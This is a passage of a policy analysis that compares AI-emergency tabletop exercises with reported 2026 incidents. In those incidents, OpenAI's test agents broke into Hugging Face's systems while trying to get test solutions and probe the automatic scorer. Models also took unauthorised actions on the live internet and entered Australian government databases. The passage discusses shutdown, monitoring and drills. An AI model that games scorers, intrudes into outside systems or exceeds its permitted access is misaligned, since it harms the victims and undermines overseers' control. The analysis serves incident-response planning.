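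In Robot Insurgency, investigators confirm within a week that AI agents are responsible. That timing was about right for the July incident, but the speed in July depended on Hugging Face and OpenAI being willing to call each other and compare files. Hugging Face wrote about "the attacker" and the attacker's choice of model, as anyone who suspected a deliberate operation would. OpenAI's records showed that nobody had ordered the attack. If the agents had come from a laboratory that kept quiet, or from one in a rival country, Hugging Face might still have had the server's name, but it would have been hard to tell whether the server's owner was behind the attack or was another victim.

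The agents' motive took longer to establish. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said they were trying to get the solutions to a test. Five weeks later, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that most of the effort seemed to go into learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. The investigators had access to more than a thousand complete records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted to know what a rogue AI was after so they could try to communicate with it, but they had no such records and only days to respond.

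Identifying the model would not always identify the culprit either. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes an attack on South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker from China allegedly stole the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The security company CrowdStrike reported that the hacker used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell the data. In a case like this, an exercise that treats "whose AI was it?" as the main question would lead officials to the Chinese developers and Anthropic without identifying the hacker.

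### Whether the government heard

In RAND's exercises, intelligence agencies tell the players about the crisis. In the summer of 2026, the first people to know mostly worked at companies. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. In its announcement five days later, OpenAI said it was informing or working with parties including Hugging Face, its board's safety committee and the supplier of the software its agents had exploited. It didn't mention notifying a government, though it may have done so privately.

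Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which models had broken into outside systems. Four of the six were at the same organisation. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Governments that depend on spot checks of a developer's records could easily miss incidents this rare.

A government body found one case first. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Officials learned of the problem directly because they ran the test, which supports the RAND players' request for a government that can assess AI without relying on its developers.

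The Australian government may have been in a much weaker position. The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'* reports that OpenAI's models got into Australian government records in a Medicare database and tried to enter the databases of at least three other agencies. In public testimony, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, indicated that Australian officials would probably never have known if the company hadn't told them. The Western Journal is a partisan American outlet, and its brief account doesn't date the intrusion, its discovery or OpenAI's notice to the government, so we can't tell from it how long officials were unaware. If it reports Kwon accurately, though, the government depended on OpenAI's willingness to disclose what its models had done.

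The real companies were more open in these cases than companies in *Intelligence Rising* often were. But the public only knows about incidents that a company disclosed or a victim noticed, so if the real companies concealed others, they would look more honest than they are.

### Switching off and switching back on

On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the hacking tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and by the next day they had blocked new ones. Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work on that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down.

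OpenAI controlled the computers and needed nobody else's permission, yet its count of running models was still wrong six days after it reported the job done. This strengthens the most reliable finding of the Washington game, in which a worldwide shutdown took months. A government would have to ask many companies for similar lists, and some of those lists would probably contain similar mistakes. OpenAI had already stopped the dangerous tests, so it may have searched less urgently than it would have in a worse emergency. Still, the Robot Insurgency players were right to want an inventory before the crisis.

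The Washington players' greater fear was that a copy of the AI would survive on computers outside anyone's control. The incident didn't test this, because OpenAI could end the attack by switching off its own machines. A model that had copied its weights elsewhere would have required a different response, and OpenAI's success here is no evidence that such a response would work.

The decision to restart mattered at least as much as the decision to stop. OpenAI interrupted the tests on 5 July and resumed them on 7 July, after fixing the weaknesses it knew about. Agents reached the internet again within a day, and four days after the restart they were inside Hugging Face's systems. This supports Gruetzemacher's point about removing the threat before lifting restrictions, a stage that Robot Insurgency never reaches. The July incident suggests that organisers who have time for only one more turn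 should use it for the restart.

### Two companies pause

*Intelligence Rising* players never postponed a final deployment over imminent safety concerns, but in August 2026 two leading companies paused work on advanced models for safety reasons within weeks of each other.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research computers and attacked them itself to find remaining weaknesses. It also moved staff to security and safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these steps to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules define as critical.

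OpenAI paused only part of its work. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training runs were still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs, evaluations and product work continued. According to OpenAI, some of the paused work later resumed under stronger controls, and the rest stayed on hold. OpenAI described the cost as great, but the only outside figure covers just the investigation. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute for it.

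Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the end of August. Nolan (2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that it had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. Stopping these tests prevents accidents, but meanwhile the company and anyone who relies on its results learn less about what the new models can do. A government that wanted early warning might prefer that companies make the tests safer instead of running fewer of them.

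The two pauses don't show whether a company would pause because its rival had. Anthropic described its pause as a response to its own incidents, all of which became public before OpenAI announced that it had paused. The public also learned of both pauses only after they had been under way for weeks, and a company can't deliberately match a pause it doesn't know about. A laboratory that wants its rivals to slow down has to announce its pause early, in enough detail for them to check it, and neither company did this in August.

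The pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent a company from stopping. OpenAI held back its largest training runs without any public promise from Anthropic to do the same. That counts against the most pessimistic reading of the games, in which everyone races whatever the danger. However, each company could expect to resume within weeks and still be competing the following year, unlike an *Intelligence Rising* team on the last turn. Stopping was therefore less risky than it would be for a company that believed a rival was about to gain a permanent lead. A short pause in training is also easier than abandoning a finished model. The games may be accurate about the decision on the last turn, even though they were too pessimistic about earlier ones.

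No government ordered either pause, and the published reasons don't mention China. The incidents therefore provide no evidence on whether states would agree to stop, which is the question the games about a US-China pause were meant to answer.

### What outside investigators could examine

The two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist who studied the intrusion worked at OpenAI's offices a total of six days and took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The three researchers said nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it.

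The outside investigators examined how the agents behaved, but their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period began after staff had decided in June to let the test continue, and ended before the shutdown. The investigators also published without seeing OpenAI's report. The account of who knew what, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI. It includes several embarrassing admissions, which makes it more credible, but no outsider has confirmed that the list of missed warnings is complete.

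According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would need investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Narrower investigations could still give the public the basic facts sooner. Interviews matter most for improving an emergency plan, because a record of an agent's actions doesn't show why an engineer thought an alert was harmless.

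Two Moonshots players similarly depended on a company when they had to judge its claim to have built AGI. In July 2026, the company with the evidence was willing to give outsiders access. An exercise could test what officials would do if a company refused, or if it agreed but reserved the right to remove anything it considered confidential.

### What companies rehearse

AI companies hold their own exercises but publish little about them. Curi reports that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios"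 and said the company doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The scenarios Curi describes are mainly about the political reaction. The planners assume that Democrats will gain ground in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down, but will struggle because the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download many capable models. Much of the preparation is an attempt to educate members of Congress. Executives don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

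This is reasonable planning for a company, but it creates a problem for the government exercises. The Robot Insurgency players expected AI companies to provide the experts who would identify the attacker and help stop it. In a real emergency, those companies might give technical advice while arguing against a shutdown or trying to avoid blame. An exercise in which everyone from the company is a neutral adviser would leave out this conflict of interest. Organisers could assign one company player to help the government and another to protect the business, then see whether officials can tell which advice serves which purpose.

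Companies may have to discuss a proposed compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI, which Curi reports has support from both parties and some of the industry. Experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. The incident of OpenAI's forgotten model suggests a more modest first requirement, that each developer be able to list every advanced model it is running.

### From discussion to drill

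RAND's exercises are discussions, and so are OpenAI's, according to its spokesperson. In an operational drill, people actually notify everyone on the contact list, isolate computers and shut down workloads, while someone measures how long it takes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) lists "incident readiness exercises" among the requirements of Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten, but that term could mean either discussions or operational drills.

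The July incident exposed faults that people would be unlikely to find by talking. A discussion group could easily agree to analyse an attacker's commands with the best available model, but a team that tried it would find that the provider's safeguards blocked the request. In a tabletop exercise, a manager could honestly say that the company can shut down a family of models, and only someone who searched the whole system afterwards would find the version that was still running.

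OpenAI has since adopted rules that a drill could test. Responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 19 July, OpenAI took about eleven times as long to begin stopping the tests. The company is also defining which behaviour requires escalation, who may stop a run and who must approve a restart. It is building tools to halt a given type of test everywhere at once, and to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. Somani and colleagues or RAND's players had asked for many of these measures, but OpenAI presents them as responses to the incident and doesn't credit an exercise.

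Under the new 30-minute rule, a test should pause when staff are unsure, rather than continue as it did in June. The rule will work only if the alert reaches someone and counts as severe enough. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the system's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so success on the July records doesn't show how well it would catch something new. OpenAI also runs automated attacks to test its defences. These attacks can reveal a gap in a network, but not whether a tired engineer will stop an expensive run.

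A drill could begin early on a Sunday with a harmless program that imitates an agent behaving in a way the monitors haven't seen before. The organisers would tell senior managers in advance but not the staff on duty. They would record when someone noticed, when someone with the authority to pause the run did so, and how many copies of the program the staff missed. The duty officer would then try to call the government's contact for AI emergencies, to test whether there is one and whether anybody answers at that hour. Before restarting the tests, the staff would have to convince a colleague who had not taken part in the response that they had found the cause. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over its server. A colleague who asked whether the staff had found the cause might have learned about the messages other staff had seen in May and June.
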